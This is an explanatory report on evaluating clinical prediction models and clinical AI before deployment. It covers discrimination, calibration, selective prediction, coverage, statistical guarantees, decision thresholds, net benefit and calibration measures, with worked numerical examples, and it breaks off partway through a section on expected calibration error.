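# Calibration-aware evaluation of clinical AI before deployment

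## What calibration, coverage and a safety guarantee mean

Clinical AI systems use patient data, such as blood tests, scans or medical notes, to estimate what illness a patient has or what will happen next. The output may be a probability, a single diagnosis with a confidence score, or a set of possible diagnoses. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and help decide whether to prescribe a statin.

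Calibration-aware evaluation means testing a clinical AI system's probabilities as well as whether its answers are right. Evaluators compare the stated probabilities with what happened to real patients. If the system hands uncertain cases back to a clinician, they also check whether it does better on the cases it keeps. Several groups of researchers want developers and hospitals to run these tests before a system is used with patients.

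### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose 200 people come to an emergency department with an infection, and a model estimates each person's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within two days. The model estimates a risk of 10% for 100 of them and 40% for the other 100. Within two days, 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second develop sepsis.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To calculate it, evaluators pair each patient who developed sepsis with each patient who did not, and work out the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, counting a tie as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the example, there are 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of one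 patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 3,600 pairs and the lower score in 600, and the remaining 3,300 are ties, so AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a sepsis model is well calibrated if 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop sepsis, and 40% of those with a predicted risk of 40% do.

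A second model might double every risk, to 20% and 80%. The patients stay in the same order, so every pair is ranked as before and AUROC is still 0.70. But the probabilities are now twice what they should be. If the department gives immediate antibiotics to anyone whose risk exceeds 15%, it treats 100 people using the first model and all 200 using the second, so the second model doesn't help it decide whom to treat.

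*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then receive advice against advanced surgery.

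Real models show smaller distortions. *Calibration*, an earlier paper by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on data from 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had very slightly better discrimination than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

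A model can also be well calibrated without discriminating between patients at higher and lower risk. Because 50 of the 200 emergency patients developed sepsis, a model that gave all 200 a risk of 25% would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

Medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers often use "calibration" differently, which causes confusion later. Medical statisticians attach the probability to the outcome, as in "this patient has a 20% risk of sepsis". Machine-learning researchers often attach it to the model's answer, as in "the model answers 'no sepsis' with 80% confidence". In this second usage, calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

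### Selective prediction, prediction sets and two kinds of coverage

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a limit and refers the other cases to a clinician. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) also uses. For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

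Suppose the first sepsis model predicts "sepsis" when the risk is above 50% and "no sepsis" when it is below. Across all 200 cases, it predicts "no sepsis" every time and is wrong for 50 patients, an error rate of 25%. Entropy is higher at a risk of 40% than at 10% because 40% is closer to 50%, so a suitable limit on entropy refers the whole 40% group to a clinician. The model then makes predictions for only the other 100 patients and gets 10 wrong, which lowers the error rate to 10% but leaves half the patients for a clinician to assess.

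The doubled model doesn't allow this trade-off. Its two risks, 20% and 80%, are equally far from 50%, so any limit either keeps both groups or refers both. If it keeps both, the model predicts sepsis for everyone in the second group, which is wrong for 60 of them, and misses 10 cases in the first group. Its error rate is then 35%, although its AUROC is the same as before.

Calibration and selective prediction are less closely linked than this example may suggest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a confidence score for selective prediction only has to rank cases from most to least likely to be right, and need not be a true probability. Doubling the risks causes harm because it changes that ranking. A model that exaggerated its confidence everywhere but kept the ranking would still refer the right patients at any given referral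 rate, though the probabilities it showed to clinicians would be wrong.

The answer rate of a selective system is the share of cases it answers itself. An error rate on the answered cases means little without the answer rate, since almost any model can reach a low error rate by answering only the easiest few. Coverage-controlled performance is performance on the answered cases, reported at stated answer rates. For the first sepsis model, this is 25% error at an answer rate of 100% and 10% error at an answer rate of 50%. Designers can fix the error they will accept and look for the highest answer rate, or fix the answer rate and look for the lowest error, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains.

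Other systems always respond, but with a set of possible diagnoses that grows as the model becomes less certain. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, give an example in which the task is to classify microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. For one image, the prediction set contains "normal colon mucosa", which is correct, and "cancer-associated stroma", which is not. Set coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. A system could reach 100% by listing all nine types every time, so set coverage needs to be reported with the size of the sets, much as an error rate needs to be reported with the answer rate.

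Researchers use "coverage" for both of these quantities. Geifman and El-Yaniv use it for the share of cases a model answers, as do Lechuga López and colleagues. Kladny and colleagues, like writers on prediction sets generally, use it for the share of sets that contain the correct answer. If a vendor's document tells a hospital that a system has "90% coverage", this could mean that the system refers one case in ten to a doctor, or that it leaves the correct diagnosis off its list in one case in ten. The error rate can be calculated from coverage only in the second sense, where it is 100% minus the coverage.

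### What a statistical guarantee contains

A statistical guarantee is a bound on an error rate that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions about the data. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a compact version for selective prediction. The user picks the highest acceptable error rate on answered cases, r*, and a small probability δ that the method may fail. The method then uses a sample of labelled cases to choose which cases the model will answer, in such a way that

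Pr(R > r*) < δ

where R is the true error rate on the answered cases and the probability is taken over the random draw of the labelled sample. In one of their experiments, on a large collection of photographs named ImageNet, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence while the model answered almost 60% of the images. (An error here meant that the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses.)

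That claim has an error limit of 2% and a confidence level of 99.9%. It applies to photographs of the kind in ImageNet, so it implies nothing about chest X-rays. It also assumes that the labelled images and the later ones are independent draws from the same source. The claim is meaningless if the error limit, confidence level, population or assumption is missing.

A good average test score is weaker than a safety guarantee. Suppose a model makes 2 errors on 100 answered test cases. Its measured error rate is 2%, but luck plays a large part in a sample that small. Using the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv build on, we can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 6.2%. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the measured rate is still 2%, but the bound falls to about 2.9%. A hospital that can tolerate 3% errors has enough evidence only from the larger test, although a report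 of the average alone would look identical for both.

Conformal prediction, a popular method of building prediction sets, guarantees that the set for a new patient contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least, say, 90%. The theorem in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) requires the new patient and the labelled cases used to set the threshold to come from the same distribution.

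Neither form is a guarantee about an individual patient. Sets with 90% coverage over 1,000 patients could include the right diagnosis for 860 of 900 people with a common disease but only 40 of 100 people with a rare one. Coverage of 90% for each kind of patient would be better, but mathematicians have shown that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, except by listing every possible label. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates this result. Calibration has the same limit. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues calls correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics a "utopic" goal.

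Riley and colleagues explain that if a model estimates a patient's five-year risk of death at 0.3, about 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics should die within five years, but nobody knows whether this patient will be one of them. The 0.3 is also uncertain, because a model built on a different sample of patients would have produced a different number. CRASH, a model for traumatic brain injury, reports this uncertainty as an interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Riley and colleagues want prediction models in general to quantify this uncertainty, but acknowledge that other researchers argue against presenting it.

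### Who asks for this evidence, and the main doubts

This report examines the demand that, before clinicians use a clinical AI system, its developers show that its probabilities are calibrated and that it performs acceptably on the cases it answers, at stated answer rates. Few sources ask for exactly this. Most ask for only one of the two, or for both in looser terms.

After an intensive-care study in which referring uncertain cases often lowered performance on the remaining cases, Lechuga López and colleagues call for "calibration-aware evaluation to provide strong guarantees of safety and robustness". Evaluation alone cannot provide such guarantees. A calibration plot, or a curve of performance against answer rate, becomes a guarantee only when someone specifies an error limit, a confidence level and the population it applies to.

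Medical statisticians have argued for longer that evaluations should assess calibration. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues cited systematic reviews which found that studies assessed calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models still omit calibration more often than any other measure. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, written for the statisticians' initiative STRATOS, says every evaluation should report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. The version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list, which does not include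 performance after uncertain cases are referred.

The broadest backing for calibrated uncertainty estimates comes from *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus guideline published on behalf of 117 experts from 50 countries. Its recommendation on quality control is that uncertainty estimates "should be provided (and calibrated)" so that users can see how certain a result is. The experts rated quality control as "recommended" for research tools and "highly recommended" for tools meant for deployment, and all 30 of the guideline's recommendations passed with less than 5% disagreement. Kladny and colleagues write that *FUTURE-AI* "explicitly demands" calibrated uncertainty, which is a little strong for a voluntary guideline. Lekadir and colleagues deliberately avoid prescribing techniques, and they don't specify a measure of calibration or a level that a system must reach.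 They also place the recommendation in the deployment phase, with monitoring and user feedback, rather than among the evaluations before deployment.

In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) comes closer to setting a condition of use. Kelly proposes that vendors make explicit promises about calibration, performance in patient subgroups and behaviour under uncertainty. The health system would check the evidence, including measures of abstention, and could suspend an AI system that breaks these promises. Kelly concedes that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold.

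The main doubts are whether calibrated probabilities lead to better decisions, whether hospitals have enough labelled cases to support a useful guarantee, and whether results from one group of patients hold for the next. Van Calster and colleagues write that good discrimination and calibration do not justify concluding that a model is fit to guide ovarian surgery, because neither measure accounts for how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary operation. Kladny and colleagues aimed for 90% set coverage using only 10 labelled images to set the threshold, and coverage fell below 85% in 19% of their trials. Distribution shift, a difference in patients, equipment or practice between testing and use, undermines the assumption behind every guarantee described above. Even an ordinary move from a university hospital to a regional one where fewer patients have the disease can cause it, and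 a model that was well calibrated before may then overestimate everyone's risk.

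## Fixing the decision, the threshold and the tolerable error

An evaluation starts with what clinicians will do with the model's output. Surgeons at an oncology centre can use ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors elsewhere can use the same output to decide whether to refer a woman to such a centre. An unnecessary referral does much less harm than an unnecessary major operation, so a risk of malignancy that justifies the referral may not justify the operation. The model could therefore be good enough for one decision but not the other.

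### From harms to a threshold

The decision threshold is the predicted risk above which a clinician would act. It depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, which is also what the patient loses if the clinician misses it. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, where

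t/(1 − t) = H/B

If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, H/B is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. Experts often recommend this threshold for ADNEX. It means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, as Van Calster and colleagues explain in their 2024 guidance. When they discussed the threshold with clinicians from different countries, the answers ranged from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour) to 40% (up to three for every two malignant tumours).

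Some developers instead choose the threshold statistically, by maximising the Youden index. The index is sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags) plus specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag), minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that the index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which is almost never right in medicine, and that it implicitly puts the best threshold at the prevalence of the disease. In the ADNEX data, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour, so the implied threshold would be 49%, higher than any the clinicians proposed.

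The same weights give a score for a whole policy. Each treated patient with the disease adds B and each treated patient without it subtracts H. Dividing the total by B and by the number of patients, n, gives the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

True positives (TP) are treated patients who have the disease, and false positives (FP) are treated patients who don't. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding 50 cases among 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of a specific action in a specific setting.

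### How miscalibration makes decisions worse

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients have a true risk of 3% and the other 200 have a true risk of 30%. On average, 84 of the 1,000 have the disease, 24 in the low-risk group and 60 in the high-risk group. If clinicians treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold of 10%, then with a calibrated model they treat the 200 high-risk patients.

Another model multiplies each patient's odds, p/(1 − p), by five, so it gives the low-risk patients 13% and the high-risk patients 68%. It ranks the patients as the calibrated model does, so the two models have the same AUROC, 0.78. But both of its predictions are above the 10% threshold, so every patient would be treated.

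| Policy | Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 84 | 916 | −0.018 |
| Calibrated model | 200 | 60 | 140 | 0.044 |
| Model with fivefold odds | 1,000 | 84 | 916 | −0.018 |

A hospital would do better to treat no one than to follow the second model.

Real models can be this badly miscalibrated. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts larger coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease. Its developers oversampled the rare aneurysm cases during training, which inflated the predicted risks so much that only 5.4% as many aneurysms occurred as the model predicted. Changing a single constant in the model brought the ratio of observed to predicted aneurysms to 1.00, although the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to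 2.00.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated 500,000 patients at a time, varied how common the disease was and how well the model discriminated, and then distorted the correct risks in different ways. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit, sometimes below that of treating everyone or treating no one, which is how they define a clinically harmful model. This happened when a model overestimated risk at a threshold above the event rate (the share of patients who have the disease), or underestimated risk at a threshold below it. Predictions that were too close to the average lost some benefit but never became harmful. Miscalibration did less damage when the model discriminated better.

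Hoessly explains this pattern. A model beats treating no one only if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone only if the event rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. The fivefold model flags everyone, so the event rate among flagged patients is 8.4%, which is below the 10% threshold. A model that divided the odds by five would err in the opposite direction, predicting risks of 0.6% and 7.9% for the two groups. At a threshold of 8% it would treat no one and have a net benefit of 0, compared with 0.004 for treating everyone and 0.048 for a calibrated model.

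Van Calster and Vickers also found harm outside simulations. They developed a model on 150 Norwegian men with testicular cancer to predict whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy held only benign tissue, in which case surgery would not help. On 315 patients in Indiana, the model's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and its predictions were too extreme. It did worse than one of the default policies at thresholds up to 15% and again between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating it removed the harm. They also cite NICE Framingham, the model that overestimates cardiovascular risk. At thresholds of around 20% and higher, using it was worse than treating no one.

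How much a given distortion matters depends on the threshold. If a model only doubled the odds in the worked example, it would give the two groups predicted risks of 5.8% and 46%. At a threshold of 10%, it would still treat the right 200 people and lose no net benefit. At 5%, it would treat everyone and achieve a net benefit of 0.036, compared with 0.053 for a calibrated model. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise finds net benefit most sensitive to errors in risks close to the treatment threshold. Even a model that beats the default policies may need recalibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, cites a miscalibrated model that beats both policies but would do substantially better after recalibration. They count that shortfall as harm too, which seems right because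 recalibration usually takes little effort.

### What calibration rules out

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) gives the best theoretical argument for requiring calibration. It proves that if a model has "moderate" calibration, which is calibration in the ordinary sense, its net benefit is at least as high as that of treating everyone or treating no one, whatever the threshold t. Everyone the model flags has a predicted risk of at least t. If the predictions are right, the event rate among these patients is also at least t, so treating them does no harm on average. The same argument shows that leaving the others untreated does no harm. Weaker forms of calibration, such as getting only the average risk right, don't give this protection.

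Hoessly qualifies this result in several ways. It holds in expectation, so a calibrated model can still do worse than a default policy in a particular sample. Nobody can confirm moderate calibration from data, particularly when almost every patient has a different predicted risk. The protection applies to the patients as a whole. Suppose the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 30% are 120 people with a true risk of 46% and 80 with a true risk of 6%. The model is calibrated because their average risk is 30%, but at a threshold of 10% the 80 would be better off without treatment. Finally, moderate calibration is sufficient but not necessary, since the model with doubled odds is miscalibrated and still makes no wrong decisions at 10%.

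### Where calibration is not enough, or not needed

A constant forecast, such as 8.4% for each of the 1,000 patients, is calibrated but useless, and the theorem doesn't exclude it. At every threshold, it only matches the better of the two default policies. An evaluation must therefore require both calibration and discrimination or, better, calibration and a higher net benefit than both defaults at the thresholds clinicians would use.

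Some tools don't need calibrated probabilities. If radiologists will read every scan by the end of the day and use a model only to decide which to read first, only the order matters, and multiplying every patient's odds by five doesn't change it. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, accept that an uncalibrated model can rank patients for review, or run at a fixed cut-off that someone has tested. It can't support a threshold that clinicians read as a true risk. The team appraised 80 studies of AI for antibiotic resistance and related treatment decisions. All 80 reported discrimination but only 23% assessed calibration, so most of these models have evidence only for ranking or for use at a fixed cut-off.

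A hospital could use the fivefold model with a fixed cut-off, treating patients who score above 40%, and would then treat the right 200. But a doctor who sees "68%" next to the name of a patient whose risk is 30% may use that number in ways the hospital never tested, for instance when talking to the family. If a developer wants an exemption from calibration, it is reasonable to ask that the software show a rank or a flag instead of a percentage.

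### Predictions that change the outcome

Net benefit counts every treated patient with the disease as a gain. That makes sense for a diagnosis, because a tumour is malignant or benign whatever the surgeon decides. It makes less sense for a prognosis, because treatment can change the outcome the model predicts, and the patients at highest risk are not always those treatment helps most.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest version of this objection. In its example, a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to keep treating only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond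 better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

Suppose a hypothetical group of patients includes 100 with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 70 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours would survive for six months. Without it, 70 and 20 would. A model trained on the old records predicts 70% and 40%, and is perfectly calibrated. After deployment, only the slow group gets radiotherapy, and 20 more people die within six months. The AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened, so anyone monitoring discrimination would conclude that the model was working better than before.

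Calibration does get worse, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% of them survive. A calibration plot would therefore reveal the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting in which the feature, the treatment and the outcome are all yes-or-no and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. They prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients, the treatment hasn't changed or the change doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

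In this setting, then, a model cannot stay calibrated if its use changes the predicted outcome, whether the change is harmful or beneficial. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and steroids and prevent the episode, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that withdrew it for poor calibration would be withdrawing a model that had helped patients.

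"Useless" is a little too strong, however, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients with slow tumours, 70% of them would still have survived, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

Retraining can also hide the harm. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, an intensive care unit doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. When developers retrain the model on these records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. That matches the new data, so the retrained model is calibrated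 to the results of the harmful policy. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but this leaves less data to learn from.

Testing before deployment relies on past records, which show risk under the care that patients received at the time. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. That prediction could be perfectly calibrated and still be a dangerous reason to send them home. QRISK3 has a milder form of this problem. Some people in its data started taking statins during follow-up, so a low predicted risk doesn't necessarily mean a low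 risk without statins.

A clinician who doesn't know how past patients were treated can misread even a correct prediction. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. Aggressive treatment might help this patient if those in the training data had minimal treatment, but palliative care is probably kinder if they had the heaviest treatment available. In the paper's simulations, a single mistaken belief was enough to make outcomes worse than with no model, even when the model was well specified and the decision maker perfectly rational.

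### Whether trials should come first

If accuracy on past patients can't show whether a model helps, there is a case for going straight to trials of patient outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best experiment to be a cluster randomised trial, which gives some randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that AI decision support systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. It calls for trials large enough to detect effects on mortality or organ failure.

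Balcarcel and colleagues also favour cluster trials but list the difficulties. Trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and they can take several years, by which time the patients or the treatments may have changed and the model may be out of date. A good result at one medical centre may not carry over to another. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) goes further and calls conventional randomised trials "ill-suited" to clinical AI, because the trial design is static and the algorithms change. It still recommends gathering causal evidence about patient outcomes, through adaptive trials and trials embedded in ordinary care, so the disagreement is mostly about the kind of trial.

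Neither side gives a good reason to skip the calibration test. A trial of the fivefold model would in effect test treating everyone, and a comparison with past records would have revealed this at a fraction of the cost. Hospitals can also repeat a calibration test at each site and after each update, which they can't do with a large trial. Whether a good result is enough for routine use depends on what doctors already know about the treatment. People at high risk of cardiovascular disease can expect to gain more from cholesterol-lowering drugs than people at low risk, so a calibrated risk is a sensible guide to prescribing them. Calibration shouldn't be enough for ECMO or palliative radiotherapy, where patients with a poor prognosis may benefit greatly. Developers would need a trial, or a model that estimates each patient's risk under each treatment option, which van Geloven and colleagues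 call "prediction under interventions".

### What to put in writing

Developers and hospitals should agree on a specification before anyone sees the test results, so that they can't choose the threshold that makes the model look best. The specification should first state who will do what, for which patients, and when. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend including only patients for whom every treatment option is still open, and making the prediction at the moment of the decision. They also want developers to state the outcome, the period it covers and the treatment under which the prediction holds. For example, a model for people who come to an emergency department with an infection might estimate "the risk of sepsis within two days if the patient does not receive antibiotics now". This differs from the risk under usual care and is harder to estimate.

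The specification should state the threshold together with the harms used to set it. Setting a threshold of 15% for immediate antibiotics means accepting between five and six unnecessary courses for each patient who would develop sepsis, and the doctors in the department should confirm that they would make this trade. If they disagree, the specification can give a range of thresholds, as it does for ADNEX, and the model has to perform acceptably across that range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a single score for this, which averages cost-weighted performance over a range of plausible disease rates.

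Severe errors need a separate entry because net benefit gives every false positive the same weight. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a model for predicting death in neurocritical care appeared to have a higher net benefit than the default policies, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk in external data survived to discharge. These errors would take up some staff time if doctors used the classification to decide whom to watch more closely, but could kill patients if doctors used it to decide whether to withdraw life support. The paper warns against using the threshold to limit treatment, and a specification should include a similar explicit prohibition.

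The error limit has to be consistent with the threshold. A minimum sensitivity, such as finding 90% of cases, can conflict with it. In the worked example, the calibrated model makes the right choice for every patient at a threshold of 10%, but it would fail this minimum because it leaves 24 of the 84 cases untreated. Van Calster and colleagues argue in the 2024 guidance that such minimums have no basis in decision theory. A hospital that finds the 24 missed cases intolerable is weighing a missed case at more than nine unnecessary treatments, and should lower its threshold. It is more coherent to limit the share of untreated patients who turn out to have the disease. This share must be below the threshold for the model to beat treating everyone. It is 3% in the example, so a hospital might set the limit at 5% and then calculate how many test cases it needs to show, with a stated confidence,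 that the model meets it.

The last entry is the list of subgroups in which the model must meet the same limits. An overall calibration plot would not reveal the 80 patients with a true risk of 6%, so evaluators will find them only if they check that group separately. The list has to be short because, as Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues point out, finer divisions leave too few patients in each group for a reliable result. It makes sense to choose the groups in which clinicians have a specific reason to expect the model to fail, like the patients with asthma in the pneumonia data.

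## Measuring calibration

To test calibration, evaluators need patients whose outcomes they know and whose data was not used to build the model. They start with a simple count, then move to finer checks, which need more patients.

### Observed and expected events

The sum of a model's predicted risks is the expected number of events. If the risks for 1,000 patients add up to 160 and 100 of those patients have the outcome, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is 100/160, or 0.63. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk. ADNEX underestimated risk in the data that Van Calster and colleagues use in their 2024 guidance. It predicted about 353 malignant tumours among 894 women, but there were 434, so the ratio was 1.23.

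*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) gives the variance of the logarithm of O/E as roughly (1 − event rate) divided by the number of events. With 100 events in 1,000 patients, the variance is 0.9/100 = 0.009, and the 95% confidence interval for the O/E of 0.63 runs from 0.52 to 0.75. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overestimate.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in O/E. Suppose a model predicts 30% for 100 patients and 10% for another 100, and 20 patients in each group have the outcome. O/E is 1, although the predictions are too high for the first group and too low for the second.

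### Intercept and slope

A logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions can reveal this kind of error:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b, with a target of 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, with a target of 0. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the odds of malignancy were on average about 2.2 times the predicted odds (e^0.81). Correcting for this raises a woman's predicted risk from 10% to 20%. The slope was 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the predictions was about right.

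A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. This often happens when developers fit a complex model to too few patients and it picks up chance patterns. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease developed at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63, so if two patients' predicted odds differed by a factor of ten, their actual odds differed on average by a factor of only about four. The intercept was −1.04, so the model also overestimated risk overall.

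Evaluators need both the slope and the intercept. The model from the previous section that multiplies every patient's odds by five has a perfect slope of 1, because it shifts all the log odds equally, and only its intercept of −1.61 shows that it overestimates risk. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in the conference abstract *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A positive intercept means that a model underestimates risk, but *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* states the opposite.

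### The calibration curve

Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee correct risks, because the regression only allows for one shape of error. A model might be right at both ends of the scale and wrong in the middle. Evaluators therefore also draw a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk. Few patients have exactly the same predicted risk, so a smoothing method such as loess or splines estimates the frequency at each point from patients with similar predictions. A perfectly calibrated model's curve would follow the diagonal. The curve for ADNEX lies almost entirely above it, which means the model underestimated risk across nearly the whole range.

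The curve needs a confidence band, because small samples can produce misleading curves. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients. The observed frequencies on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%, and from about 0% to 30% for predictions below 5%.

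Many papers instead report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected events in groups of patients with similar risks and gives a P value. The 2019 paper advises against it because the P value doesn't show the size or direction of the error, and because the test often misses miscalibration. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured how often the test detects miscalibration in a simulation where every patient's true risk was known. When predictions were wrong by one percentage point on average, the test detected the miscalibration 35% of the time, and a newer test named EDGE detected it 40% of the time.

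### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, whose 2016 proof linked moderate calibration to net benefit, arrange these properties in a hierarchy:

| Level | What it requires | How evaluators check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | O/E |
| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too close to the average | Intercept and slope |
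| Moderate | Of the patients given any particular risk, that share have the outcome | Smoothed calibration curve |
| Strong | The risk is correct for every combination of patient characteristics | No complete check exists |

Evaluators can check mean and weak calibration with data from several hundred patients, although they can never show that a model meets either level exactly. They can check moderate calibration only approximately, since the curve depends on the smoothing method and on the number of patients at each level of risk. They can't realistically check strong calibration, because even ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 possible combinations, and most datasets would contain few or no patients for many of them. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) reports that the researchers who proposed the hierarchy don't consider strong calibration strictly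 desirable either, and think moderate calibration should be the goal. For small datasets, the 2019 paper accepts a check of weak calibration alone.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually reduce calibration to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and calculate

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/n) × |p̄ᵦ − ȳᵦ|

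Here n is the number of patients, nᵦ is the number in bin b, p̄ᵦ is their average predicted risk and ȳᵦ is the share who had the outcome. Many papers replace the predicted risk with the model's confidence in its answer, and the share who had the outcome with the share of correct answers.

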